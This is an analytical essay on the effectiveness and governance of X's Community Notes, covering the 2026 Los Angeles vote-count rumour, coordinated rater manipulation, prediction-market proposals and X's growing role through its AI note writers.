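Posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But a note can't undo reposts that have already happened.

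The effect on misinformation overall is even smaller, because most misleading posts never display a note. If posts with notes would otherwise have received a tenth of all reposts of misleading content, reducing their reposts by 11.6% would lower the total by about 1.2%. This estimate leaves out deletions and any users who post more carefully, but it explains how notes can have a large effect on single posts and almost no visible effect on the platform. In an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) examined misleading tweets from before and after notes became public, first in the US and then worldwide. They found no evidence that the roll-out had reduced retweets or likes, and suspected that notes came too late.

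Buterin's claim about education doesn't depend on these totals, since a reader might learn from a few notes to doubt other posts. But Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. They also cite experiments in which fact-checking and media literacy lessons reduced belief in true information as well as false. These results don't come from Community Notes, but they are a reason not to assume that a few notes will make people better judges of other posts.

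### The Los Angeles count

*No, Spencer Pratt didn't get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, traces how a false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 began. On election night, the Associated Press's automated results feed added new votes for one group of candidates, including Mayor Karen Bass and councilmember Nithya Raman, exactly one minute before it added those for Spencer Pratt, the Republican favourite. People shared screenshots from that minute as evidence that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. In fact, he had received 21,870 in that update, more than Bass or Raman.

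Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, examined the notes data of 10 June in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). She found 60 notes on 29 posts that made a claim about the election and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim and eight defended it, but none met the threshold to be shown. The notes had plenty of ratings, and a tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked. Even the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration official, had checked the county's records and called the claim false.

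DiResta concluded that one party's refusal to accept a fact can act as a veto. That seems right, and Buterin's ten-to-one ratio can't excuse the result because, judging by the county records, the best notes' accuracy was far above 91%. His remaining argument, about respect, has some force here, because people who think every official source is corrupt might have taken a displayed note as more proof of a plot. But many people who saw those posts were presumably undecided, and they saw no correction.

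DiResta wrote about this case because the notes had failed, so it can't show how often this happens. The requirement also held back some bad notes. One draft from an X tool that combines AI with human editing initially confirmed that the screenshot was real without correcting the false claim.

### Replacing fact-checkers or relying on them

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the US and use a system modelled on Community Notes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the fact-checkers "too politically biased". Buterin's defence of leaving some misleading posts without notes assumed that other institutions would help correct them, so the defence is weaker without one of those institutions.

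Notes also draw on professional fact-checkers' work, though it is hard to say how much. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) reports that only 3.2% of 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 linked to any of 185 members of the International Fact-Checking Network. X rated 12.7% of these notes helpful, compared with 8.1% of the rest.

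The advantage of citing a fact-checker varied by language. In Japanese, 25.2% of notes that cited one passed, compared with 11.6% of all notes, while in Italian, 6.9% did, compared with 8.0% of all notes. The higher pass rates may not be due to the link itself, because fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle.

Counting links probably understates how much notes depend on fact-checkers, because a volunteer can learn the answer from a fact-check and then cite the original record. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that many official websites block automated access, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information.

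Meta had funded much of this work. Stewart and colleagues report that only 26.7% of the network's members received no money from Meta. In the network's survey, 30% of organizations expected to publish less after Meta's decision and 8% thought they might close. Twenty-four languages each have only one member organization that publishes mainly in them, so a single closure could leave volunteers with no professional source in their own language.

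### Betting on which notes will pass

Buterin proposed speeding up notes with a prediction market. In his November 2024 essay *From prediction markets to info finance*, he argued that markets could forecast the result of a slow human process that people trust. For Community Notes, traders would bet on whether a new note would eventually pass. If the market price implied a 95% probability, X could show the note immediately, and the raters' later verdict would settle the bets.

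This could help with delay, since early notes were associated with much larger reductions in reposts than late ones. But traders would be predicting what raters will decide, not what is true. A good trader in June 2026 would have bet against every accurate note about the Los Angeles count, so the market would not have resolved that deadlock.

Nobody appears to have tested such a market on Community Notes, but there have been related experiments without money. *Supernotes* (2024) describes a model, trained on millions of past ratings, that simulates a jury of raters to find drafts likely to pass. Selvam and colleagues predicted a note's helpfulness score with moderate accuracy from its text alone. Forecasting therefore looks feasible, and a trained model might do it more cheaply than a market with few traders. Because X publishes ratings only after 48 hours, traders would have to bet without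 seeing how the voting was going. Raters who placed bets would also have a reason to vote for the side they bet on.

According to LAist's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud*, some people on X treated changing odds on these two prediction markets as a sign that someone was rigging the Los Angeles count. Some influencers spread the fraud claims in posts that the companies had sponsored.

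## Whether coordinated raters, AI writers or X itself can control the notes

In July 2023 a corrective note appeared beneath a post by China's foreign ministry and then disappeared. Buterin traced it through the public data to check whether someone at X had deleted it.

Raters at first judged the note helpful, with 40 of the first 50 ratings favourable and 9 unfavourable. More objections then came in, and enough of them gave the same reason to trigger the higher threshold of 0.50. Under this rule, a note can disappear even if its helpfulness score stays the same, because a score of 0.45, for example, meets the original threshold but not the higher one.

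The audit makes a manual deletion unlikely, because the published ratings and rules are enough to explain the removal. To disguise a deletion, X would have had to plant ratings that produced the same result. But the audit can't rule out organized voting. Many people first see a note when it becomes public, and a surge of objections from them can look much like a coordinated campaign.

Buterin concluded from the case that the rules should be simpler, which makes sense when people have to download data to show that a removal wasn't censorship. He also suggested that X consider assigning notes to raters at random, so that a group couldn't all rate the same note. If X assigned each note to a random 1% of raters, an average of one person from a group of 100 would be asked to rate it.

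### What a few organized raters can do

X now does something close to this, after a study by Selvam and colleagues from Stanford and the Community Notes team. They calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness scores over the threshold for display. Such ratings could not have lifted notes that scored low enough to count as unhelpful. The calculation covers the core rating model without X's other safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often an attempt would succeed on the live site.

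As one mitigation, X calculates a second score from only the ratings it solicited, through notifications or a feed of notes that need attention. If the two scores differ too much, X holds the note back. Organized raters can still choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them about. Buterin's two lessons conflict here, since the extra check makes the program harder to follow. It also gives X some influence over the outcome, because X chooses whom to ask.

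The Chinese ministry case raised the opposite worry, that a group could hide a good note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They found that honest raters who favoured their own side could suppress most of the helpful notes without coordinating. Even when the honest raters had no such bias, the system broke down if 20% of all raters acted in bad faith.

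Twenty percent of those raters would be 2,150 people, but a group targeting a single note needs far fewer. The median note has 37 ratings, and five people could supply 14% of them. A small minority of users also produces a disproportionate share of all ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026).

At least one group this small appears to have coordinated on Community Notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked to keep notes off 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other Conservatives during the 2024 election. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets unhelpful and posted their own notes, sometimes identically worded, arguing that no correction was needed. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively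 during the election.

An unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their helpful status. It's hard to know how much the five accounts contributed, because ordinary supporters also object to a note on a prime minister's campaign tweet. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, couldn't establish who was behind the operation. It found that the group's arguments were sometimes right and that some of the group's attempts failed.

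A proposal from April 2026 would make such groups less influential. In the present model, raters have equal influence on a note's helpfulness score once the model has allowed for their friendliness and polarity. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number for each rater:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

The new term, ρ_u, measures how closely rater u's ratings follow the helpfulness scores calculated from everyone's ratings. Someone who votes purely by party, or at random, gets a low ρ_u and therefore has little influence over i_n. The current model is the special case where ρ_u is 1 for everyone.

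Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The trait seems to be real, because when they split each rater's history into random halves and estimated the trait from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. The new rule also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, which could help with late notes. But they measured accuracy as closeness to the model's own later estimate, so a rule that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also do well.

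To test resistance to manipulation, Goyal and colleagues added simulated groups of 10 to 80 raters who gave the lowest rating to well-liked notes from the other side. The new rule reduced the average squared shift in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, which means the typical shift fell by only about 4% to 22%. The rule is a useful improvement but leaves the notes far from immune, and the researchers accept that an attacker could build up influence by rating honestly for a while.

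### AI drafts, human ratings

On 2 September 2025 X admitted the first AI note writer, a program that drafts notes for human raters to judge. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Community Notes team, describes the system. Anyone can apply to run such a program from an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and isn't already a contributor. The program must first pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough of them must address the post's claims without adding opinion.

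After that, raters' verdicts determine how much a program can write. X calculates a "hit rate" by subtracting the number of notes that raters found unhelpful from the number they found helpful, then dividing by the number that had a fair chance of a verdict. A program with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can write the maximum of 500. The average human writer would score about 1.4%, so a program has to do much better than that to write many notes.

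Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note, and the usual algorithm then decides whether X shows it.

The largest of these programs is X's own Community Writer. It takes posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok whether something is true, and a model predicts which of them are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on what raters found helpful in the past, research those posts and draft notes. Filters then reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or unlikely to pass. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if they are poor.

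In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of all ratings. Miller and colleagues report that it extended coverage, since among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

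Their evidence on quality shows whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were true. Of the ratings people gave the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. The figures also partly reflect the deletions, which stop a failing note from collecting more ratings.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an independent study by the American think tank R Street, supports some of this. It covers the AI writers' first seven months, to March 2026, during which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes.

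| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that X showed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share that X showed, political notes only | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Share judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each note shown | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from writing to first verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| "Not needed" as a reason, among unhelpful ratings | 50.6% | 42.4% |

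The figures for political topics are the most interesting, because human raters so often deadlock on them. AI notes drew fewer complaints about bias and speculation, so neutral wording may well help a correction be rated helpful. But the programs also choose which posts to annotate, and some of the gap could come from choosing claims that are easier to settle. The difference in time to a verdict was not statistically significant. If that still holds, X's speed advantage comes from submitting notes earlier rather than from faster verdicts.

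AI writers were worst at deciding when not to write a note. R Street describes an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. But AI writers flagged manipulated media about three times as often as people did, which is an obvious use for them. At a TED event in April, Coleman, Baxter and colleagues (2026) discussed the example of a post about a damaged American warship with an AI-generated picture.

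### Who runs the AI writers?

AI writers came to write most of the visible notes in less than a year. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by November 2025 the most prolific contributor was a program with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, with 1,143 published notes since 1 September. The Columbia Journalism Review reported around then that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. Indicator has since followed the change in articles such as *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* and in a running *AI Community Notes tracker*, which also counts notes that AI and people write together.

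For most of that time outsiders didn't know who ran the leading programs. R Street wrote that it couldn't identify the operators, but described the most productive ones as small-scale developers, often individuals. In May 2026 Indicator described them as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". That autumn X's engineers published their paper and code. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing*, a column she wrote with Indicator's editors, that these showed X itself operated the bots behind most of the published notes.

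| Period | Writers | Share of displayed notes | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 8 AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's Community Writer (6 accounts) | 55% | DiResta |

X says that users still decide. No note appears unless human raters agree on it, and the Community Writer uses the same public interface, entry checks and quotas as everyone else's program. X has also released its code and prompts under an open-source licence. Keith Coleman told Indicator that people "clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number being shown.

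DiResta objects that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and that X has now reclaimed much of that power. She thinks X's bots win through scale and cheap access rather than better writing. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of their notes pass, which is similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific people. Posts on X are among the most cited sources in notes, and X's engineers can search them and run Grok for free. DiResta built her own AI note writer for the 2026 midterms, and says running one means "paying to correct the lies other people get paid to post," since she would have had to pay for both the searches and Grok.

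X can't make raters approve a note, but it has a lot of influence over which notes they consider. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted notes in about 40,000 cases, and about 3,600 notes appeared on the site. X's filters discarded roughly five drafts in six before any rater saw them. Those filters predict what raters will approve, so they are likely to drop some accurate corrections that one camp would reject. Outsiders can use the open code to see how the filters work, but they can't use it to fully explain what a Grok model writes or leaves out.

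People can still write a note on any post, which limits this power as long as they keep doing so. Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive", and the total has grown. X showed 86% more notes a day in the four weeks to 20 September 2026 than in the four weeks before AI writers arrived. But if the Community Writer wrote 55% of them, everyone else's notes came to about 84% of the old total (45% of 1.86). Some of those came from other AI writers, so the number of displayed notes written by people has probably fallen by at least a sixth. Volunteers may be moving on when they see that an AI has already written a note, or they might have written less anyway.

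### No override button

The designers of Community Notes say that no override button exists. Buterin's audit and the published code are both consistent with that claim. An outsider who reruns the code should notice if X shows or hides a note against the program's result, so an occasional secret intervention would be risky for X.

But X can influence the notes without overriding any of them. It writes the rules, asks selected raters for their opinions, and now drafts most of what the public sees. Indicator (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, complained in February 2025 that Community Notes was "being gamed". If X changed the algorithm in response to such a complaint, the change would apply to every note and appear in the public code. That would be much better than secretly deleting a note, but users would have no vote on the change.

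Anyone could use the public data to check how ratings produced a verdict, but the data revealed less about who was involved. Specialists who studied the AI writers closely didn't learn for months that X was running most of them. This matters because credible neutrality has to be visible to outsiders. DiResta's objection doesn't depend on showing that X's notes are slanted, because outsiders have to keep checking for slant if the company is the largest author.

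Human rating is the main stage that X doesn't supply, and there is pressure to automate it too. R Street recommends adding AI raters to address the shortage of volunteers, but giving their ratings less weight than people's and labeling them clearly in the data. Adding AI raters would make it harder for X to say that users decide, especially if X ran them itself.

Buterin pointed out in 2023 that users can't switch to a different algorithm, and this limitation has become more important as X's role has grown. Anyone can download the public ratings and calculate which notes the rule that Goyal and colleagues designed would favour, but only X can put those notes beneath the posts.
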